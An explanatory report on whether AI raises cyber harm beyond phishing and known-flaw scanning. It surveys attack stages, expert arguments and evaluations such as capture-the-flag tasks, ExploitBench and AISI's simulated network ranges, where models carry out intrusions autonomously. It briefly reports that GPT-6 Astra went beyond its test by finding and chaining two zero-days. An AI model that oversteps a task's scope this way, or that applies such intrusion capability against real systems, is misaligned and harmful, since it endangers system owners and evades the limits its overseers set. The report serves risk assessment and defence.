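# Whether AI increases cyber harm beyond phishing, social engineering and scanning for known flaws

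## What the question asks

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system, or to stop it from working, against its owner's wishes. Criminals do this for money, governments for intelligence or advantage, and some people for a political cause or for enjoyment. Attackers have long used software to save work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new kind of tool because they produce both fluent text and working code.

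For several years, many security experts thought AI helped attackers only with the easy parts of an attack. They thought a model could write a scam email or help search the internet for machines with known flaws, but could not find an unknown flaw in well-defended software and use it to break in. Judging whether that view still holds, and whether victims lose more because of AI, requires knowing roughly how an attack works and what would count as an increase in harm.

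### The stages of an attack

Security specialists usually divide an attack into stages. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses four: survey, delivery, breach and affect. Lockheed Martin's better-known Cyberattack Chain has seven, and Google DeepMind's testing framework, described in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), is based partly on those seven. A companion catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, lists specific techniques attackers have used in real incidents.

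During the survey, the attacker picks a target and studies it, looking up its staff on LinkedIn and scanning its network to learn which software and equipment it has. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position where an attack can work, for example by emailing an infected attachment, setting up a fake website or giving away an infected USB stick at a trade fair. In the breach, the attacker uses a vulnerability (or flaw), which is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The code or procedure that uses the vulnerability is called an exploit. Some breaches need no exploit because the attacker uses social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving access or money.

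Initial access is the step in which an attacker first gets into the victim's systems. The first machine is rarely the final target, since it may be an ordinary employee's laptop with nothing of value on it. So the attacker moves to other machines in the same network (lateral movement), looking above all for an administrator's account, which gives access to many more systems. After that, they steal files, redirect payments or shut systems down.

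The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 involved all of this. The company passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, described the attack to a Senate committee in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024). On February 12 criminals used compromised credentials to log in to a remote access portal. The portal did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. The intruders moved to other systems on the network, copied data out and, nine days after getting in, launched ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. Witty decided to pay the ransom. By late April UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans to support health providers. The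 stolen files could have included data on a substantial proportion of the American population.

Witty mentioned no unknown software flaw, though the investigation was still under way. The attackers got in by very simple means, but Witty called their lateral movement afterwards more sophisticated. A very large loss can follow from an easy first step, and an attacker may want AI's help with stages that involve neither phishing nor a new flaw.

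### Easy work and hard work

Phishing is the mass mailing of deceptive messages that ask for passwords or bank details, or that steer people to a fake website. Spear-phishing is phishing aimed at a chosen person. Scanning is automated probing of large parts of the internet, usually for machines with a known flaw. A known flaw, also called an "n-day", is a vulnerability that someone has already disclosed. A patch usually exists, but many users have not installed it.

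Mass phishing and scanning count as easy partly because the attacker does not care who the victim is, so an attack can succeed even if nearly everyone ignores the email or has patched the machine. The tools are also free or cheap. NCSC calls them "commodity" tools and notes that attackers of every skill level tend to try them first. With a known flaw, someone else has already done the difficult part by finding it, and has often published an exploit too. Spear-phishing fits this group less well because NCSC counts it among targeted attacks, for which the groundwork can take months.

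A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so has not patched. People also use the word for an exploit of such a flaw. Definitions vary a little. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, include any flaw without a public patch, even if the maker knows about it. Google's threat analysts, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, count only flaws that someone maliciously exploited before a patch came out. Their tally therefore leaves out zero-days that nobody used or nobody noticed.

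Attackers use zero-days mostly against targets that install their patches. Organisations that fall behind on patching are open to attacks through known flaws, which are far cheaper to exploit. Zero-days are most useful against a hardened target, meaning a system that its owners have configured and defended to resist skilled attackers.

The best figures on how long the work took before AI come from Ablon and Bogart, who used a private research team's data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. Once the team had found a usable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to produce a fully working exploit. Almost a third took a week or less, about 10% took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. These figures understate the total time because they leave out the search for the flaw, which people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart generally takes longer than writing the exploit.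 They also come from specialists who could reuse pieces of earlier exploits on platforms they knew well. But they count calendar days, which overstates the working time for some exploits that the team left half-finished for months while it did other things.

An exploit for a hardened target can take much longer to develop. Ian Beer, of Google's security research team Project Zero, spent six months of 2020 on one that gave complete control over any iPhone within Wi-Fi range, according to Fox Business' *Google researcher discovers iPhone vulnerability allowing hackers 'complete control' of device*.

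Attacks are difficult partly because one flaw is often not enough. Modern browsers and phones keep their components separate, so an attacker who takes over the part that displays web pages is still confined to it. Getting out takes a second flaw, and taking over the whole device may take a third. Several exploits used in sequence form an exploit chain. As makers have improved their products' security, some attackers have had to lengthen their chains. Charrier and colleagues report that several of the chains discovered in 2025 contained three or more vulnerabilities. Every exploit in a chain has to work, so if, for example, each of three exploits independently succeeded 80% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only about 51% of the time.

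Exploits for browser zero-days sell for between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars, according to *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a 2026 commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Tuncdogan adds that specialists have often needed months or years to find, check and weaponise such flaws, and that language models are now automating several parts of the process.

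Even without a team of experts, though, a well-funded attacker could buy zero-days on the market long before AI could help. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable one for almost any target, and that labour accounted for less of the cost than scarcity and usefulness to the buyer did. If that is right, cheaper labour should matter most to attackers whom the market has priced out, and to the overall supply of exploits.

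Other attack tasks are of medium difficulty. When a software maker announces a flaw and releases a patch, attackers can race to write an exploit before users install the fix. Writing the exploit is harder than scanning for victims afterwards, and Charrier and colleagues see the time between disclosure and widespread exploitation shrinking. An AI system that sped up exploit writing would add to harm beyond phishing and scanning, even if it never found a zero-day. So would one that helped intruders with lateral movement.

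### Capability, use and harm

People who argue about AI and hacking often mix up three claims: that models can carry out some kind of attack (capability), that attackers actually use them to do it (use), and that victims lose more as a result (harm). Evidence for one claim doesn't automatically establish the next, so each needs its own.

Beer's iPhone exploit, which didn't involve AI, shows the gap between capability and harm. The capability was real and alarming, but there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real victims, and Apple fixed it.

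Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), both researchers at Cisco, argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that many people who test models wrongly treat success on a hacking task as direct evidence of risk. Risk also depends on how often attackers would choose to use a model this way and how much damage that would do. Attackers would choose a model only if they found it simple enough to use, or cheaper, easier to scale or better at evading defences than their existing methods.

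Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. By the time they wrote, several studies had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails. But the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably never the bottleneck. If losing a source of free domain names could cut phishing so sharply, more well-written emails might not increase it much. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

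This is decent evidence that a new capability need not change attacks straight away. It is weaker evidence about later effects because, as the paper acknowledges, attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools. Counts of phishing attacks also don't show whether the attacks became more effective. If criminals sent the same number of emails but fooled twice as many people, the count would stay flat while losses rose.

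Attackers do not publish their methods, so a lack of recorded AI-made exploits does not prove that no one has made any. There is also no widely accepted framework for evaluating what AI systems can do in cybersecurity, according to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation in the United States.

### What would count as a meaningful increase

AI's effect on cybercrime, or its uplift, is the difference between what attackers achieve with AI and what the same attackers would have achieved over the same period without it. A rise in cybercrime after AI arrives is not enough to show that AI caused it, because crime might have grown anyway as more business moved online or more people took up extortion.

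That comparison has to include the tools attackers already had. Tuncdogan points out in the RUSI commentary that programs such as Metasploit made parts of hacking semi-automatic in the 2000s and caused similar worries. These programs became standard tools for both attackers and defenders. A model that does only what Metasploit does gives an attacker little uplift.

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where AI lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where it makes attacks faster and more numerous. The experts who expected AI to help only with easy work were in effect predicting throughput uplift and little else. But throughput can do plenty of damage, as some simple arithmetic shows. For any one kind of attack over a year:

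**harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses these four factors, with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. It presents one of the published risk models meant to give real estimates of the factors. The numbers that follow are invented.

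Suppose that without AI, 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts, for a total of 10,000. If 2% succeed, there are 200 successful attacks. If each causes $50,000 of harm, the total harm is $10 million.

Suppose the attackers then get an AI system that helps with easy work. They make three times as many attempts, but the success rate falls to 1% because the extra attempts are careless or hit better-prepared victims. With 30,000 attempts and 300 successes, harm rises by half to $15 million, even though the attackers do nothing new.

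Suppose instead that the 1,000 attackers carry on as before, but AI lets one group find a zero-day and carry out one extra attack that costs its victim $20 million. Total losses triple from $10 million to $30 million, but the number of successful attacks rises only from 200 to 201, which is too small a change to notice in a count of incidents.

AI increases cyber harm in both cases, but it increases harm beyond phishing, social engineering and scanning for known flaws only in the second. Which case is worse depends on how often the big attack happens. If it happened once in ten years, it would add an average of $2 million a year, less than the $5 million a year from the extra easy attacks.

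Harm might also have risen without AI. If the number of attackers would have grown to 1,200 anyway, harm would have reached $12 million, and AI would account for only $3 million of the rise to $15 million. Similarly, without AI, the group behind the $20 million zero-day attack might have bought an exploit or logged in with a stolen password, as the intruders at Change Healthcare did. If one of these alternatives was available to the group and would have caused the same loss, AI changed how the attack happened but did not increase the harm. How often such alternatives exist depends partly on the share of breaches that begin with each method.

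## The argument that AI only speeds up easy attacks

People who think AI helps attackers only with easy work hold that view for different reasons. Some argue that a language model cannot find anything new because it predicts likely text. Others note that models kept failing at long tasks, and that the attackers investigators could observe used them for routine work. Still others think the supply of exploits is not what limits harm, so even a model that wrote excellent exploits would add little to victims' losses. Many people hold more than one of these views, but different evidence bears on each, and the third could be right even if the first two are wrong.

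### The argument from design

Developers train language models to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in very large amounts of text. Shannon Davis, in *Separating AI Hype from Reality for Defenders and Adversaries*, an article for the software company Splunk from 2025 or later, concludes that such models "don't discover zero-days or invent exploits". Davis argues that they produce text that sounds plausible given their training data, and that they lack information about the inside of the victim's systems. On this view, they help attackers only with routine preparation, such as writing boilerplate code, improving the wording of emails and summarizing notes on a target.

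Martin Zugec, a technical director at the security company Bitdefender, made a fuller case in The Hacker News in April 2026. Zugec argues that hacking is a search for an anomaly, the one way in that breaks the usual conventions, while a model tends to give the most common answer. Zugec compares the model to a satnav, which gives every driver the standard route and never shows the gap in the fence.

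Both writers also point out that a model may answer the same request differently each time, while attack code has to work consistently. Zugec imagines ransomware that gets its encryption keys wrong 5% of the time. Victims pay because they expect to get their files back, so they would stop paying once they heard that some files could not be recovered.

A model that produces likely text can still produce something new, because what counts as likely depends on what the model has just read. If it has read code that fails to check the length of its input, the likeliest next sentence in a careful review may be that the check is missing, even if nobody has ever written about that code. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker has missed, and it can be a familiar kind of mistake. A model can also guess many times, with a test program to show which guesses work. If each guess had an independent 1% chance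 of finding a particular flaw, 300 guesses would find it about 95% of the time.

Zugec concedes some of this, noting that newer models had begun to find complex flaws spread across separate parts of a program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by experts from many countries published two months earlier, described AI as already particularly good at finding flaws. One of Google's AI systems had found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. So the strong claim that models cannot find unknown flaws at all was out of date when Zugec wrote.

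The point about consistency is better, but it applies only to malware (malicious software) that gets new code from a model while running on the victim's machine. If a model writes an exploit beforehand, the attacker can test and correct it until it works. Zugec also accepts that a person working with AI can quickly produce code that is mostly reliable, though easy to detect.

### The argument from the track record

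A more modest claim is that models could not yet do the hard parts of an attack reliably and attackers were not using them for those parts. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, is an early official statement of this claim. NCSC rated how much AI would help different attackers up to 2025 as minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" or significant, in increasing order.

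| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
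| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

NCSC expected exploit development to keep depending on human experts, so any limited gain would go to attackers who were already capable. It thought the most capable states might have enough malware to train a specialised model. But the forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI. NCSC advised keeping that assumption under review, because a breakthrough could matter a great deal for zero-day exploits.

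Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), published in January, examined the requests that known government-backed hacking groups had typed into Gemini, Google's chatbot. Groups from more than 20 countries had used it, mostly for fixing code, translating, writing and looking things up. Their research on vulnerabilities focused on publicly reported ones. Google found productivity gains but no new capabilities, and called AI "not yet the game-changer" that some people made it out to be. For skilled attackers, it compared AI to Metasploit, an existing hacking toolkit. That April, in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Sandra Joyce (2025), a vice president of Google's threat intelligence group, repeated that AI was making existing phases of attack more efficient and that Google had seen no fundamentally new attacks.

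This is good evidence of how attackers use AI, but it covers only one company's chatbot and the groups Google could recognise. Gemini also refused the more openly malicious requests, so the records show what attackers could get from a product with safeguards. They don't include attackers using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

Several specialists voiced similar doubts in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, an undated article from after late August 2025. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, said early attempts to have an AI break into a network on its own had not produced great results. "I'm not worried," he said of the overall risk. John Halstead, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), said attacking critical infrastructure involved widely varied tasks and a lot of independent action in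 unfamiliar systems. Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security company ESET, thought a model that could act without a person giving it a purpose was still far off. The article was mainly about catastrophic attacks, such as one on a power grid, so these doubts apply less to AI that helps with smaller tasks, such as writing an exploit for a company's email server.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the technical reasons. AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. One system finished in the top 3% of a security contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional-level one. As of February 2026, nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish, although one developer had reported an intrusion in which its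 model did 80–90% of the work.

Critics questioned even that case. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* (undated, but written after the developer, Anthropic, disclosed the campaign) cites Anthropic's admission that the model sometimes made up data, including passwords that didn't work. Automation loses much of its benefit if a person has to check everything. Attackers who rely on a company's model can also lose access as soon as the company notices them. The same article describes a claim by MIT Sloan and the firm Safe Security that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-enabled. Its publishers temporarily withdrew the claim after security researchers dismissed it.

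### Early warnings that the limit was temporary

Some of the people behind these cautious assessments also warned that they might not hold for long. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, NCSC still expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new ones, and thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. But it now expected the most significant development to come from AI that helps people find and exploit flaws. It thought AI would very probably make skilled attackers who can adapt or build their own models better at discovering zero-days, and added that "technical surprise is likely". Sixteen months earlier, it had rated AI's help with exploits as minimal for most of the capable groups.

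The main reason to expect change was how quickly AI was improving. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) already described AI's abilities in cyber offence as advancing significantly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives rough figures. In 2023, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year's experience. In 2025, they began completing tasks that typically need ten years or more. Completing some expert tasks doesn't show that a model can break into a defended network, but anyone who had treated the 2023 results as a fixed limit would have been wrong within two years.

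Failures on long tasks could also decline faster than expected. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the attack about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete it about 82% of the time. Real agents can sometimes recover from mistakes, so this calculation understates their success rate, but a modest gain in reliability can still be enough for an agent that usually fails to start succeeding most of the time.

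Schneier sounded much more alarmed in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, which he wrote with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron and published on Schneier on Security on October 10, 2025. They wrote that AI agents already rivalled elite human hackers and sometimes beat them. In their view, an agent could be useful to an attacker by excelling in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, and they expected AI to eventually excel in all four. Average criminals could then get rare expertise cheaply. Attackers might even look for new flaws during an operation instead of months in advance, which would leave defenders very little time to patch.

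Schneier's comment in Transformer, "I'm not worried", is hard to reconcile with the essay's mention of a possible "singularity event for cyber attackers". Part of the difference is that in Transformer he was judging AI's overall effect on attackers and defenders, and he expected defenders to gain in the long run. He also said there that AI would get better at launching attacks, and he called the period before then "kind of scary". The essay ends by describing its forecasts as speculation.

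Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, disagreed with the less worried people in the Transformer article for another reason. She argued that people have never used systems like these before, so there is no record from which to estimate the risk, and "we might feel safer than we are". Her argument is a reason not to treat a short run of mild incidents as proof that the risk is low, though it doesn't show that the risk is high.

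Google revised its view within the year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using malware that called on a language model while running. Some of this malware was experimental. One program that Russian military hackers used in Ukraine used a model to generate commands for gathering documents, but a competent programmer could have written those commands by hand. The technique was new, but it had little to do with finding flaws or breaking into hardened systems. The next edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, reported that Google had still not seen government-backed groups achieve breakthrough capabilities.

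Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026) argues that AI companies would delay attackers by a few months at best if they cut off their access. Schneier says smaller open models, especially several working together, are just as good as the leading companies' models and will pass from person to person without any safeguards. Even if he overrates them, open models only have to reach the level at which a closed model became dangerous, which they can do while still trailing the best models.

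### The argument that exploits are not the bottleneck

Even if these warnings are right and models can write exploits for hardened software, victims might not lose much more than before. Halstead told Transformer that his team was calm partly because cyberattacks had done so little damage so far "in the grand scheme of things". NotPetya, self-spreading malware that struck Ukraine in 2017, was possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, causing about $10 billion of damage. It affected more than 100 countries, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. Halstead estimated that most other very large attacks caused hundreds of millions of dollars of damage.

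Jiwon Lim makes a related case in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, written after April 7, 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Lim accepts that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, but argues that most attackers who use AI still rely on existing methods, which AI makes faster and cheaper. Lim calls this "a change in timelines, not in type". Lim thinks groups of middling ability benefit most, because they know enough to check a model's work but used to lack the staff to operate at scale.

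As evidence, Lim cites findings that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and that weaknesses in identity, such as stolen passwords, played a material part in almost 90% of the cases the security company Palo Alto Networks investigated. Luke McNamara, a senior threat analyst at Google, similarly said in late 2025 that AI had played no part in some of the most damaging breaches (Computer Weekly, *Google: Don't get distracted by AI, focus on real cyber threats*).

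These figures support the argument less directly than they seem to, because an intruder can use an exploit to get in and then work with the tools already on the machine. An attack without malware may therefore still have needed an exploit. TechInformed reports that in the 2024 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, exploits were the most common way in (33%), ahead of stolen credentials (16%) and phishing (14%). Those exploits include ones for known flaws, so the figure doesn't show that zero-days matter much. It is still much safer to claim that most attacks need no zero-day than that they need no exploit.

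The safer claim holds up however good models become, because it concerns where losses come from rather than what AI can do. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, counting stolen money, incident response and spending on defence. If zero-day attacks cause a share *s* of those losses, and AI multiplies the number of such attacks by *k* and nothing else changes, total losses rise by *s* × (*k* − 1). With an invented share of 2%, or $10 billion, doubling the number of zero-day attacks would raise total losses by only 2%, and a tenfold increase would raise them by 18%, or $90 billion. A 20% rise in losses from all other attacks would add slightly more, $98 billion.

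Someone can accept that models find zero-days and can run long attacks unaided, and still expect most of the extra harm to come from ordinary crime. Even so, that harm could be serious. Lukosiute and colleagues note that a rise in harm of about 20%, which attackers could achieve just by using existing methods more efficiently, would cross damage thresholds at which some AI companies say they would need more safeguards. Zugec suggests how this might happen. Human hackers have limited time, so they go after victims who can pay a lot, but if an automated attack costs $5, a $500 ransom from a small business is worth collecting.

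The argument is weakest for rare, very large attacks. The sum above assumes that each zero-day attack does as much damage as before, but one destructive worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, could make that assumption wrong. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from July 2026, Halstead and Luca Righetti conclude that the main bottleneck for attacks like NotPetya is the exploit, which has to work on widely used software, spread without anyone clicking on anything and give the attacker extensive control. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits, they think the added damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. Halstead had earlier pointed to NotPetya as a reason for calm, so this is an important qualification.

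Past damage may also be low for reasons that AI could change. The Center for AI Safety's undated *Cybersecurity and AI* attributes the lack of routine infrastructure failures more to attackers' restraint than to good security. It cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that American agencies say placed hackers inside the networks of ports, energy and water systems so that they could disrupt them later. Fear of retaliation may restrain a government but might not restrain a small group with the same abilities. Still, the worst imaginable attacks are far beyond anything on record. Matthew van der Merwe, in a July 2026 report for GovAI, describes a catastrophic attack on the American power grid as a roughly week-long blackout for about 100 million people. That would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

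### What would test each premise

| Argument | Premise | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A system that predicts text cannot find a flaw nobody has described | Confirmed discoveries of unknown flaws in real software |
| Design | Models are too inconsistent to produce working attack code | Repeated controlled tests of exploits that models write |
| Track record | Agents lose their way in long attacks | Trials on simulated networks, with and without defenders |
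| Track record | Attackers use AI only for routine work | Investigations of real attacks and AI companies' records of misuse |
| Track record | These limits will last | Results from successive models on the same tests |
| Bottleneck | Most losses come from attacks that need no zero-day | Statistics on how breaches begin and what they cost |
| Bottleneck | More exploits would not lead to many more, or much worse, attacks | Trends in zero-day use, risk models and expert estimates |

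Total losses are the hardest of these to measure. Lukosiute and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion for the yearly cost of cybercrime, so an increase of $100 billion could easily go unnoticed. They think the data are too incomplete to directly show a gradual rise caused by AI, so they suggest looking for AI-generated code in malware samples, tracking what criminals say about AI tools on their forums, and watching for changes in the labour market for fraud.

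## Controlled tests on exercises and simulated networks

Testers can check whether a model can do the hard parts of an attack by giving it a goal on a computer or network that nobody depends on and counting how often it succeeds. Unlike investigators of real attacks, they can repeat the same attack many times and try successive models on it. The tests range from short exercises to simulated company networks. They mainly help to assess two premises of the argument that AI speeds up only easy attacks: that models are too inconsistent to produce working attack code, and that they lose track of what they are doing in long attacks.

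### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security exercise. The tester hides a short piece of text, the "flag", somewhere the model should not be able to read, such as a protected file on a server. To get the flag, the model might have to find and exploit a flaw in the server, or work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Scoring is simple because the model either produces the right text or doesn't. Since a model may behave differently each time, testers repeat each task and report the average success rate.

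AISI uses 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In 2024 the best models could barely complete the beginner-level tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, given five runs at each task, succeeded 73% of the time at expert level.

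An average of 73% could mean that the model always solves the same three-quarters or so of the tasks, or that it solves every task about three-quarters of the time. In the second case, a second try at each task would raise its success rate to about 93%. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models are too inconsistent to write working attack code, at least when they can test the code before using it.

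An important reason exercises are easier than real work is that someone has planted a flaw, so the model can rely on there being one to find. The consultancy Booz Allen tested how much this matters, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Models scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, whether they were American or Chinese, open or closed. All nine leading models scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large piece of widely deployed code. One flaw is a very small sample, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat a high score on exercises as proof that a model can find zero-days.

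### Writing exploits for known flaws

Exploit-building benchmarks give the model an already disclosed flaw and test whether it can write a working exploit. Attackers face the same task when they rush to use a flaw before people install the patch.

One such benchmark, ExploitBench, uses flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It has 20 serious flaws across 13 releases of Chrome, according to MindFort's *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity*, and a model succeeds only if it gets a real copy of the browser to run code that the model chose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100%. The model before it scored 78.5%, according to Alex Goryachev's blog post on the release.

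The perfect score could reflect contamination, in which a model reproduces answers from its training text. That text may include explanations of old flaws and even finished exploits. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public only between June and August 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. But it scored only 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post.

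Contamination may not explain all of the fall from 100% to 39%. Google keeps strengthening Chrome, so recent flaws may also be harder to exploit than old ones.

Even 39%, or about eight of the 20 flaws, would be useful to an attacker. The damage is limited because Chrome normally updates itself, so an exploit for a patched flaw soon has fewer victims. An attacker also usually has to combine a V8 exploit with others to take over the whole computer.

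While working on the recent flaws, Astra went beyond what the test asked by finding two zero-days and using them in an exploit chain. OpenAI says it was reporting both zero-days to the software's maintainers. Astra had at least some of the ability that the nine models in Booz Allen's test lacked. OpenAI obtained these results with the access it gives approved security specialists, so an ordinary user could not expect the same help.

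### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A real intruder has to do much more than write one exploit. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising whole attacks, test whether a model can carry an attack through every stage, as the intruders at Change Healthcare did. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute first adapted public capture-the-flag tasks, then built its own ranges because those tasks were too simple, unrealistic and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

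The best-known of these ranges is The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. AISI records how many steps the model completes and whether it finishes the attack.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so the share of steps a model completes overstates how much of the work it has done.

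A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer version was better. If both were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would appear by chance about 37% of the time, given nine successes in 20 attempts overall. It is clearer that models could now finish the range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second to do so, according to AISI, so the skill was not limited to one company's model.

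Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed an average of 17 steps in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, averaged 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. TechInformed reports that the two agencies concluded Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Its score matters even though the American models did better, because attackers can run an open-weight model without safeguards.

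AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it at first. Because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. These successes on a simulated site weaken John Halstead's doubts about AI attacks on infrastructure, but they are far from showing that a model could cause a blackout.

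A 30% success rate is more useful to an attacker who can try again after failing. In ten independent attempts, that attacker would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. In a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the security staff, who could then stop later attempts. AISI's early ranges had no security staff and did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

### Zero Energy

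The designers of The Last Ones deliberately left a route through the network. A model that completes it has found a path that experts knew was there, which does not show that it could break into a network whose owners have tried to close every path. AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to test that ability. It published the results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

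Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to design, build and secure it, and did not deliberately leave a way in. NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts, protection for traffic inside the network, and software on individual machines that detects and blocks attacks.

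Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a username or password for the company's systems. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no other guidance. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median time and cost of the successful attacks.

| Model | Release | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
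| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects to some news coverage that compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range, because building a network is a different task from breaking into one. A fair comparison would need skilled people attacking the same range.

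GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so it was reliable on this network under these conditions. It may not always succeed, but if its true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed 12 times out of 12 less than 5% of the time. Seven months earlier, Mythos Preview could not have been called reliable even on the much easier Last Ones.

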